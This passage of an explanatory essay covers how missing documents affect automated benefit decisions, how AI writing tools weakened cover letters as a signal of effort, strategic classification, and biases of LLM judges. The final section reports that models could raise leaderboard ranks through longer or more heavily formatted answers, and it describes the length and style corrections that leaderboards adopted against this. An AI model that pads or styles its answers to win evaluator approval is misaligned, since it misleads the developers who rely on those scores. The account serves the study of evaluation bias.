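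An online form can have stricter requirements than the law. For example, it may require a bank statement when a letter from the bank would meet the legal requirement. If the law does require a missing document, that is a reason to ask for it, not evidence that the claimant has no need. The effect of a missing document is hardest to challenge when an AI system uses the absence as an input to its decision, since the claimant may never learn that it counted.

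### How a blank enters a model

Most models need a value in every column, so developers have to do something about the blanks. They can drop every incomplete case from the training data. They can fill in a typical value, such as the average bank balance. Or they can add a *missing-data indicator*, an extra column that contains 1 if the item is missing and 0 if it isn't. (Some programs learn for themselves how to treat a blank, which has much the same effect as an indicator.)

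In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past claims, 800 were complete and 200 lacked a bank statement. Half of each group were in rent arrears. Among the complete claims, clerks made awards to 90% of the people in arrears and to 50% of the others, on other grounds. Among the incomplete claims, they made awards to only 50% of the people in arrears and 10% of the others. The balance on the statement never affected a decision, and people with incomplete files were in need as often as people with complete ones.

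A model with an indicator can match the clerks' decisions exactly:

total = 2.2 × arrears − 2.2 × missing

It converts the total into a probability in the same way as the British journal tool. A claimant in arrears who sent no statement has a total of 0, because the missing statement offsets the arrears. That total gives a probability of 50%, the same as for a claimant with a complete file and no arrears.

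| Claimant | Truly in need | Model with indicator | Blanks filled in, no indicator | Trained on complete claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears, complete file | 90% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| No arrears, complete file | 50% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| Arrears, statement missing | 90% | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| No arrears, statement missing | 50% | 10% | 42% | 50% |

The model with the indicator fits the past decisions best, but it scores everyone with a missing statement 40 points too low. Filling in the blanks treats the two groups alike, but the old refusals still lower everyone's score by 8 points. Training on complete claims gives the right score for everyone, but only because the example assumes that the two groups were equally needy. If some people had left out the statement to hide their savings, part of the indicator's weight would be justified. As with the letters that nobody followed up,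 the office could find out whether this had happened only by checking some of the incomplete claims.

### Children missing from the training data

Dropping incomplete cases from the training data causes problems when the finished model has to score such cases. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a model that a Latin American government used to find children in need of protection. The model covered 3.9 million children and used 280 variables from sources such as the census, schools and criminal records. Each month it produced lists for local offices, with alerts for the children at the top of the risk scale.

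The developers excluded children without information on their parents, as well as everyone aged 16 or 17, from both training and testing, but the system still scored them. A child with no recorded parents therefore got a score based on data about children whose parents were recorded, and the tests didn't measure how accurate that score was. Even among the children tested, the model missed about one in four of those whom the authorities later separated from their families.

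Scores also differed widely depending on whether a child's records included information about the parents. Children with data on their mother were 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk prediction as children without it. For data on the father, the ratio was 0.35. These figures compare different children, so they don't isolate the effect of missing data as a matched-pair test would. Missing data on the father may simply indicate a single-parent household. But if the model uses it that way, a clerk's failure to record a father could raise a child's score.

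Some people have almost no records. Many migrant children in the country had no national identification number, and the model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the migrant children were plausibly at greater risk. If so, their lack of records made them look safe, much as an algorithm that predicted costs rated American patients who rarely saw a doctor as healthy.

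Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, delivered these findings in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it. Eticas assumes that the system is still running.

### The argument that burdens direct aid to the needy

Some economists defend tedious forms on the ground that they keep out people who don't much need the help. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word *ordeal* for a cost that people must bear to qualify for aid and that does nobody any direct good. Eyal and Herlitz give form-filling as an example, along with travel and long waits. The argument has five premises:

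1. The office can't observe need directly. If it could, it would simply pay the people in need.
2. People in greater need gain more from the aid.
3. People compare what they would gain with what the ordeal would cost them, and apply only if the gain is larger.
4. The ordeal doesn't cost needy people so much more than others that it cancels out their larger gain.
5. The money saved does more good than the ordeal does harm.

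In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, a payment would give one eligible person 100 units of wellbeing and another 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 units deters the second person and leaves the first with a gain of 89. The first person has lost 11 units and the second has lost 10, so the saved payment must do at least 21 units of good elsewhere to make up for this. It easily could if it went to another person like the first.

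Now suppose the first person has severe depression, so that gathering the documents is a burden of 105 units, while the second keeps tidy files and faces a burden of only 5. The first gives up and the second applies. Nichols and Zeckhauser recognise this danger and conclude that a restriction must burden impostors substantially more than it burdens the people the aid is for.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, work this out in a small model of disability benefits, with one group that is able to work and one that isn't. People differ in how much they like working, and the model spreads these preferences evenly over a range. When applying becomes harder, the share of a group that applies falls by:

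extra cost to that group / width of the range

When applying becomes harder, the group whose burden grows more loses more applicants. An hour in a queue costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings, which would improve targeting by deterring people who need help less. A complicated form is a greater burden on people who struggle with forms, some of whom struggle for the same reason that they can't work. Providing complete documents takes both time and skill, so we can't predict from theory alone whom that requirement will deter.

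The argument for ordeals doesn't support a model that lowers applicants' scores for blank fields without telling them. An ordeal sorts people by letting them decide whether the aid is worth the trouble, and applicants can't factor in a penalty they don't know about.

### What happened when applying became harder or easier

Staff at the US Social Security Administration's local offices help people apply for disability benefits and collect their records, while examiners elsewhere decide who is disabled. When an office closed, the medical standard stayed the same but help became harder to get. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later, before and after the first closing.

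After the closings, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, so the chance that an application succeeded dropped by about 7% (0.84/0.90 ≈ 0.93). That chance would have risen if the extra trouble had mainly deterred weak claims. The closings had the largest effects on people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Some of the drop in the success rate may also have come from people who still applied but sent weaker files because they had no help. That would not support the defence of ordeals either, because these people took on the burden and were still refused.

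Crowding at the neighbouring offices accounted for 54% of the fall in applications, longer drives for only 4%, and other difficulties of switching offices for the rest. By the government's own standard of disability, the closings did 5.4 times as much harm as good. But if only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, the closings did more good than harm.

In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who probably qualified for SNAP, the American food benefit, but didn't receive it. They randomly assigned these people to three groups. One group got a letter saying that they probably qualified, another got a similar letter with the number of a charity whose staff would fill in the application and help collect the documents, and the third got no letter. After nine months, 6% of the people who got no letter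 had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got the plain letter and 18% of those offered help.

People who enrolled because of the letters were less needy and less sick than those who enrolled unprompted. SNAP pays less to people with more income, and enrollees' monthly benefits averaged $146 in the group without letters, $115 with the plain letter and $101 with the offer of help. The old barriers had therefore kept out people who were somewhat better off, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

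But about 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than the callers on every measure of health and income. Opening official post and making a phone call are small barriers too, so the experiment shows only who responds when an office lowers one barrier, not who would respond if it removed them all.

The study also gives an unusually clean measure of the effect of help with paperwork. About 30% of people called in response to either letter. Among callers offered help, 60% applied and 45% enrolled, compared with 31% and 23% of callers who only got information. Officials approved roughly three-quarters of the applications in every group, so the help seems to have worked mainly by getting more people to apply. The help cost about $60 for each extra person enrolled, compared with $20 for the plain letter.

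### Indiana's automated welfare offices

In 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process its welfare cases. People would apply online or through call centres instead of through their own caseworker. The new system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties before Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared counties with and without the system to measure its effects.

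Workers in the system followed fixed rules, with no trained AI model involved. They took scanned documents and tasks from a computerised queue, and the state kept the final decision. A single missing document could lead to a refusal, and staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate. Refusal letters never specified the mistake.

In many cases the claimant had sent the missing document. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. A model later trained on these files, with an indicator for missing documents, would give people lower scores because of the contractor's failures.

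One year after a county joined the system, the number of people on SNAP was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. Enrolment fell by 24% in TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children, and by 4% in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. TANF families had far more chances to miss a document, because they had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid patients usually renewed once a year. Four years after Indiana abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower.

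Wu and Meyer found that, among people renewing their benefits, the system removed those with lower incomes, less education and more disability. Among new applicants, it mainly deterred the less needy. They argue that an ordeal drives away both people who don't think the benefit is worth the trouble, who are more common among new applicants, and people who can't manage the paperwork, who are more common among those renewing.

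This may explain why the barriers in Pennsylvania kept out people who were better off, since everyone there was a potential new applicant. It doesn't explain the Social Security closures, which also affected new applicants but screened out people with little education. Disability claims need medical records and a long account of the applicant's daily life, so the kind of paperwork probably matters as well as when people have to complete it. An office that wants to use forms as a filter would have to test them on its own claimants, and the case for filtering this way at renewal looks weak.

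### Lost forms and gaps in employment

The largest recent example of automated gates comes from Medicaid. During the pandemic, states kept people enrolled without the usual checks, and in 2023 they began to review everyone again. By the autumn of 2024, more than 25 million people had lost coverage. According to KFF, an American health research organisation, about seven in ten of them lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, rather than because the state had found them ineligible. Some had found other insurance and had no reason to reply, so the figure isn't a count of wrongful removals.

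These systems, too, mostly followed fixed rules. States must first try to renew a person's coverage from data they already hold, so that the person doesn't have to fill in a form. In 2023 federal officials found that the systems in about 30 states made this check for the whole household instead of for each person. If a parent's income needed further proof, a child who plainly qualified could lose coverage as well. The states had to restore coverage to nearly half a million people.

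Employers screen work histories in a similar way. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, found that about half of the companies filtered out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. The filter excludes these applicants whether they were ill, had a baby, looked after a parent or were in prison. It is usually a fixed rule that an employer switches on in its recruitment software, separate from the AI scoring that some of the same products offer.

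An applicant who explains an employment gap has left no information missing, and a language model could read the explanation, which a date filter can't do. But a model trained on past hiring decisions could learn to reject people with gaps because the filter rejected them, just as the benefits model learned to penalise a missing statement. Replacing the filter with AI wouldn't help in that case.

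### AI that checks case files

Agencies now use trained models on case files, though often to find errors rather than to decide who qualifies. From October 2027, American states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. Many already use predictive models to choose which cases staff should recheck. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates the effect of having a large language model also read each file before payment and flag discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

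In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions began at or above the threshold. Combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where the combination and risk scores alone both worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Much of this advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags are right, and that a reviewer needs five minutes to check a flag but ten for an ordinary check of one part of a case. The advantage remained after many changes to these numbers, but nobody has tested the method on real case files.

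Incomplete records cause problems for both tools. The risk model doesn't score cases with incomplete inputs, so the simulated reviews exclude them, and households the state has underpaid may stay underpaid. The language model can't flag income that nobody reported. It could flag that an official failed to obtain a required proof, but Chohlas-Wood warns that such reviews might slow approvals or lead to burdensome requests for more documents.

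The penalty could make that worse. The government calculates the error rate from a sample of households that receive SNAP, so it leaves out households that the state wrongly refused. A state may lower its error rate by asking for one more payslip, and the rate doesn't rise if an eligible family gives up. States that adopt such tools should therefore also count incomplete and abandoned applications.

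### AI that helps people apply

Digital forms can cause difficulties before any model reads them. *UK*, an Amnesty International press release about the Department for Work and Pensions, quotes the researcher Imogen Richmond-Bishop, who argues that success often depends more on fitting "rigid digital categories" than on eligibility. One claimant, who described herself as "quite illiterate", couldn't open the letters the department sent to her phone. The press release blames AI and digital systems together, but this claimant would have had the same problem without AI.

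A chatbot might help some of these people by explaining a letter or listing the documents they need. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), Jo, Zhang and colleagues built one using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Indiana's official manual for SNAP and TANF. They tested it with ten people who had each been rejected for SNAP at least once. Some expected to speak more freely to a chatbot than to a caseworker because they would feel less watched. The researchers also found that a chatbot could add burdens of its own and that people might trust it too much. They instructed theirs to admit uncertainty and to warn users that it could be wrong.

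The researchers recruited the ten participants from an online forum about food benefits and interviewed them over Zoom. Nine had a bachelor's or professional degree, and on average the participants rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5, so they were not the people who struggle most with forms. The study also did not measure whether the chatbot led to more complete applications or more awards.

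In the Pennsylvania experiment, still the best-measured benchmark, telephone help from the charity's staff roughly doubled the share of callers who enrolled. An agency could repeat the experiment with a chatbot in place of the staff, and record both how many people enrolled and how needy they were. A chatbot would presumably cost less per person, but it would reach only people who go looking for it, and it could not help a claimant whose documents the office had lost.

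## Visible effort as a signal before and after AI writing tools

Economists who defend tedious forms argue that the tedium can sort people, because only those with enough to gain will put up with it. Employers have used cover letters in a similar way. A programmer who writes a letter about one employer's project has spent time that could have gone into other applications, and the employer may infer something from that. Unlike the readers who rated a poem higher when told it took 18 hours to write, this employer need not value effort for its own sake. The letter is a *costly signal*, an act that shows ability because it is easier for able people than for others. AI writing tools have made writing such a letter easy for almost everyone.

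### Why only some people write the letter

The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the main example. The same reasoning applies to cover letters. Suppose an able programmer's work is worth $200 to an employer and a less able programmer's is worth $100, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes the able programmer $40 worth of time and effort. It takes the less able programmer $120 worth, because they need much longer to work out what the job involves.

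If the employer believes that only able programmers write such letters, it will pay $200 to people who send one and $100 to people who don't. The letter then raises a person's pay by $100, which is worth a cost of $40 but not $120. Only the able write one, so the employer's belief turns out to be correct. This works whenever:

cost to the able < gain in pay < cost to the less able

If the letter always takes the less able three times as much effort as the able, it separates the two groups whenever it costs the able between about $33 and $100.

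The letter does not improve the work. If half the programmers are able and nobody writes letters, the employer pays everyone the average value, $150. With letters, able programmers keep $160 after their costs and the others get $100. If the letter cost able programmers $60, they would keep only $140, and both groups would be worse off than without letters. But no able programmer could gain by being the only one to stop writing letters, since the employer would then pay them $100. Spence found the same waste in his own example, where a more demanding signal used more resources without sorting people any better.

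Now suppose an AI tool cuts the cost of the letter to $1 for everyone. If a letter still brings an offer of $200, everyone sends one. The employer then finds that its hires are worth $150 on average and lowers its offer to $150. Applicants may still send letters, because an employer may assume that anyone who doesn't is worth only $100, and it makes sense to spend $1 to avoid that lower offer. Spence describes requirements like this that persist even though they convey no information.

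Making a signal easier to produce does not always destroy it. If AI made all letters ten times quicker to write but able programmers were still three times as fast as the rest, employers could ask for something ten times as demanding. The signal fails when everyone can write even the best letter with little effort. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about a paper of the same name, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can narrow the differences between people or reveal skill more sharply, depending on conditions. It might reveal skill more sharply if skilled people get much more out of the tool.

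Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that tailored letters also used to show interest in the job. An employer may want to know who is likely to accept an offer as well as who would do the job well, but a chatbot can write an enthusiastic letter to any employer.

### What employers valued on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this theory in *Making Talk Cheap* using Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers around the world reply with a price and a brief written proposal. The site gave them records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers there can get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

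To measure tailoring, the researchers used Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick to score proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the post, avoided stock phrases and understood the goal. The other four were relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific criteria counted double, but a proposal scored zero on them if the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer. Total scores could range from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

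The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period after March 26, 2024. The dollar figures cover applications that employers probably looked at. They show how much a worker would have to cut their price to improve their chance of winning the job by the same amount.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
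| Value of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Did tailoring predict a five-star result among those hired? | Yes | No |
| Did time spent on the application predict one? | Yes | Yes |

Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half on an application. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored proposal was therefore a rough sign of effort, which in turn was a sign of good results. Employers valued the job-specific criteria but showed no detectable interest in the other four, which included clear English. They seem to have responded to signs that a worker had thought about their project, and hardly at all to fluency.

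In April 2023 the site added a tool that wrote a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the tailoring scale, and among these, the ones workers spent longer on scored lower. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the text.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, so uniformity doesn't explain why employers stopped valuing tailoring. Hiring managers have complained to LeadDev, a trade publication, that cover letters now sound alike, but letters with the same tone can still differ in how closely they address the job.

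### What the researchers simulated

The site's data can't show whether employers now hire less able people, because nobody records ability. AI may also have changed the market in other ways, for instance by making programmers more productive. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a mathematical model of the market and fitted it only to data from before ChatGPT.

In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort comes more easily to abler workers, as in Spence's theory. The researchers estimated workers' abilities from their prices and the time they spent. Tailoring had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while reputation, country and speed in applying together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Abler workers also tended to have somewhat higher costs of doing the job.

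The researchers then simulated the same market without informative proposals. Workers competed on price, and employers could judge ability only from reputation, country and speed. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers with high costs lost the most, at 24%, because they could neither show their ability nor compete on price. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers were very slightly better off, because lower pay made up for weaker workers.

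The 19% and 14% figures describe a market in which proposals have no value as a signal and nothing has replaced them. In the real market, employers still gave tailoring more than half its old value in 2024, and they could always set a test. The estimates of ability also depend on the assumption that effort on a proposal reveals ability. A brilliant programmer who finds writing in English slow and unpleasant would tend to look mediocre in this model. The model is therefore much better suited to showing what good programmers lose when the signal disappears than what poor writers gain.

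### How employers reacted to the writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) look more closely at the writing tool's launch on April 19, 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it. Employers couldn't see who had access, but the researchers could, and they also knew which letters workers had written with the tool. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how well a letter was tailored to the job post by counting the words the two shared, giving more weight to unusual ones.

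To isolate the tool's effect, the researchers compared the change among workers who had access with the change among workers who didn't. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and actual use raised it by about 1.3. Workers whose earlier letters had been the most generic improved most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, from 7.4% to about 7.8%, but this result didn't hold up in robustness checks.

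Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch, and the link with job offers disappeared. The fall in the callback link was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51%) than among those who hadn't (28%). The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Writing a careful letter by hand therefore helped applicants less than before, because employers couldn't tell that they had done so. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%.

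These market-wide changes are before-and-after comparisons, with no control group of employers unaffected by AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool, and GPT-4 may have contributed to the changes. The drop is good evidence that AI writing weakened the signal, but weaker evidence that this tool did so.

The two studies use the same website, so they don't confirm each other independently. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade tailoring, and such models may favour text written by AI. Cui and colleagues avoided this possible bias by counting shared words, and they still found that employers cared less about tailoring.

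They found no change in pay or in the shares of jobs filled and completed. This result doesn't contradict the simulated 5% fall in pay, because the real signal had only weakened and the data cover just five months after the launch. It suggests that employers quickly found a partial substitute for the signal.

Many of the human employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within a month, but a classifier trained on hiring decisions from 2021 would keep rewarding tailored letters until someone retrained it. The language models that scored job applications in Pagan and colleagues' study still strongly rewarded similarity to the advertisement, several years after chatbots had made that similarity almost effortless to produce.

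Cover letters may still matter in other settings. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly. That would help careful writers only where recruiters can tell which letters people wrote.

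### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientists also judge each other partly by their writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. To find the ones written with AI, they compared the words in each abstract with those in older, human-written abstracts and in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

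More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them, even though the papers with signs of AI were more complex on average. Reviewers' scores showed the same reversal for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, which included rejected papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research, but there are other possible explanations. Their detector probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the papers it catches may come disproportionately from people who pasted in the output with little editing. In that case complex prose would indicate carelessness. Reviewers may also mark down writing that sounds like a chatbot, whatever the quality of the research. Publication can't settle which explanation is right, because presentation can sway the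 readers who decide what to publish. The study does show that an editor who treated complex writing as a sign of quality in 2022 would have been misled by doing the same in 2024.

### When a scoring rule makes people improve

Employers and editors changed what they rewarded after people changed how they wrote. *Strategic classification* is the study of what happens when people know roughly how a rule will score them and adapt to it, and of how to design the rule accordingly. Much early work in the field treated every such response as cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that some people respond by getting better at what the rule is meant to measure.

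They use the example of a teacher who grades a test and some homework. Suppose points rise in proportion to time spent, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour spent on ways to cheat in the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. Cheating raises either mark faster than studying does, but studying raises both at once. To match one hour of study, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. Studying is therefore the fastest way to raise the overall grade, as long as each mark counts for less than two-thirds of it.

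The general condition for this example is:

(test points from study / test points from cheating) + (homework points from study / homework points from copying) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. When the sum is below 1, students who want the best grade won't study at all, however the teacher weights the marks.

If a chatbot now makes copying ten times as productive, at 30 points an hour, the sum falls to 2/3 + 2/30, or about 0.73, because 40 minutes of cheating and 4 minutes of copying can replace an hour of study. Ignoring the homework doesn't help, since cheating is still the fastest way to raise the test mark. But if the teacher supervises the test so that an hour of cheating adds only 1 point, the sum rises above 2, and a grade based on the test will make students study.

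Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that more complicated formulas can't overcome this limit. If the desired effort can be induced by any grading rule in which better marks never lower the grade, a simple weighted sum can induce it too. By the same logic, an employer who replaces a checklist with a more complex model gains nothing if the model scores applicants on the same easily faked features. The model has to detect something harder to fake, or the employer has to ask for different evidence.

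They argue that keeping the rule secret is a poor alternative because people work it out from the decisions and insiders learn it first. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who know only part of the rule. Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information* that, under fairly general conditions, the more a good score is worth, the less the score reveals about people who can game it.

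A rule can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that if a child welfare tool counts past use of public services, families may avoid food aid for fear of looking risky.

### Who gains when letters stop counting

Losing the signal seems to hurt able people without credentials, who could once get noticed by writing a thoughtful letter, and to help able people who write badly and never got noticed that way. To see how both can be true, suppose 40 of 100 programmers are able. Twenty of the able programmers write easily, and a tailored letter costs each of them $40. The other 20 find writing as hard as the 60 less able programmers do, and a letter costs each of them $120. In each able group, half have a track record that proves their ability.

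The table shows what each person keeps after paying for any letter. In the first column, employers rely on letters alone. In the second, AI has cut the cost of a letter to $1, and employers still have only letters to judge by. In the third, employers have turned to track records.

| Programmer | Letters before AI | Letters after AI | Track records after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, writes easily, has a record | $160 | $139 | $200 |
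| Able, writes easily, no record | $160 | $139 | $124 |
| Able, writes with difficulty, has a record | $125 | $139 | $200 |
| Able, writes with difficulty, no record | $125 | $139 | $124 |
| Less able | $125 | $139 | $124 |

If letters stop signaling ability and employers use nothing in their place, able people who struggle to write gain $14, but so do the less able. If employers turn to track records instead, able people who struggle to write gain a great deal, but only if they have a record. Newcomers who write well lose the most. Real employers used both letters and records all along, so the actual shift is less extreme.

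The studies provide better evidence that AI helps people write than that it helps them get chosen. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists posted more papers after they began using AI, relative to similar scientists who had not. The increase was 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. AI may not account for the whole increase, since people may adopt it just when they have more to write. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, studied 21 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became markedly more complex in 2024, especially among authors working outside the English-speaking world. They suggest that AI may help these authors meet the language demands of English-language journals.

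More papers and richer vocabulary don't guarantee acceptance, though. On Freelancer.com, the writing tool had at most a small effect on callbacks, and employers there had never shown much interest in clean English. Weak writers probably have more to gain where readers penalised bad grammar, which may be true of journals and graduate admissions.

Relying more on track records helps people who already have one. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied had never won a job on the site, although they sent only 21% of the applications. Neither Freelancer.com study reports how newcomers' chances changed, but it is reasonable to predict, as Cui and colleagues do, that newcomers lose out. The shift could do more harm in other markets, because a school leaver has no reviews at all. In science, Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely on authors'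 reputations and institutions instead, which would undo some of the gains made by researchers at little-known universities.

Track records have an advantage over letters, since a worker usually has to do good work to build one. But they also reflect earlier hiring decisions. A programmer who won jobs in 2021 because of well-written proposals now has reviews, while an equally good one who wrote badly may have none. As with the benefit claimants whose letters nobody followed up, clients can't tell from the missing reviews what that person could have done.

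Employers can avoid some of this by creating new evidence themselves. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer learn from an applicant's work what it can no longer learn from a letter. A paid trial or a supervised work sample gives newcomers who write badly the same chance as those who write well. Either one costs more than reading a letter, and an employer with 60 applications can offer it to only a few people. If the employer picks those few by reputation, newcomers will never get a trial, so it would have to reserve some places for people without a record.

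## Length, formatting and tone in LLM judges

AI developers comparing two models have much the same problem as an employer with 60 well-written application letters. Both models write fluently, so it is hard to tell which gives better answers, and nobody has time to read thousands of replies. Developers often leave the comparison to a third model, called an LLM judge.

### How a judge reaches its verdict

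A program inserts the question and the answers into a fixed prompt and sends it to the judge. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used with seven judges. Each judge had to decide which of two answers was better overall, meaning "more accurate, complete, and reliable". It had to write a rationale of two to four sentences and then name A or B; ties were not allowed. Li and colleagues kept the criteria vague on purpose, because a detailed marking scheme would have built in their own view of what matters.

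Other developers have the judge score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 7, and then compare averages. This needs fewer calls when there are many models to rank, but two answers of different quality may get the same score. Having the judge choose between two answers avoids that problem, but some judges favour whichever answer comes first or last, as the résumé screeners did. Careful developers therefore submit each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

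Reversing the order of the answers does not correct a preference for length, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. The prompt's wording may encourage this preference, since a judge asked for the more "complete" answer has some reason to pick the longer one. Presentation may also matter more when the prompt does not include the correct answer, as it seemed to when o3 graded proofs without a reference solution. A judge can respond to layout even though it reads plain characters, because chatbots format their answers in Markdown, which marks headings with hash signs and bold type with asterisks.

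### Correcting a leaderboard for length and style

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They put the reworded list in front of the original, so the new answer made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the repetitive answer more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

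AlpacaEval was a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 model compared each new model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could raise a model's rank by making its answers longer. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted a regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that predicted the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the difference in length to zero and used the predicted win rate. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

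People also like long answers, however, so Chatbot Arena needed a correction of its own. Its visitors ask a question, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for one. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the site's team added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + aL + bH + cI + dB)))

L is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length. H, I and B are the same measure for the number of headings, list items and bold passages. The team rescaled each one so that a difference of one standard deviation counts as 1. The regression estimates the four weights and the models' scores together. It can separate the weights from the scores because a model's answers vary in length from one vote to the next. If a model tends to win with its long answers and lose with its short ones, the regression attributes the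 difference to length.

The weight on length was about 0.25, and the other three were around 0.03 or less. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a total of 0.41 in the formula. Length accounts for 0.25 of that, and the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. In the actual rankings, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

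AlpacaEval later adopted the length-controlled win rate as its main measure, and Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, made style control the default for its text ranking in 2025.

If long answers also tend to contain more useful information, the regression can't separate the effects of the two, so these corrections remove credit for both. The weights are also averages, so the adjustment is the same whether someone wanted a detailed lesson plan or a yes or no. The four terms covered only length and layout, so a model could still gain votes by sounding friendly or sure of itself.

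### Polishing both answers and padding one

An experiment can avoid the first of these problems by fixing in advance which answer is right. Li and colleagues took 2,092 questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, each with a known answer. GPT-4o expanded most of the correct answers into short explanations and wrote a competing answer for each with one deliberate error. The error was an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing condition.

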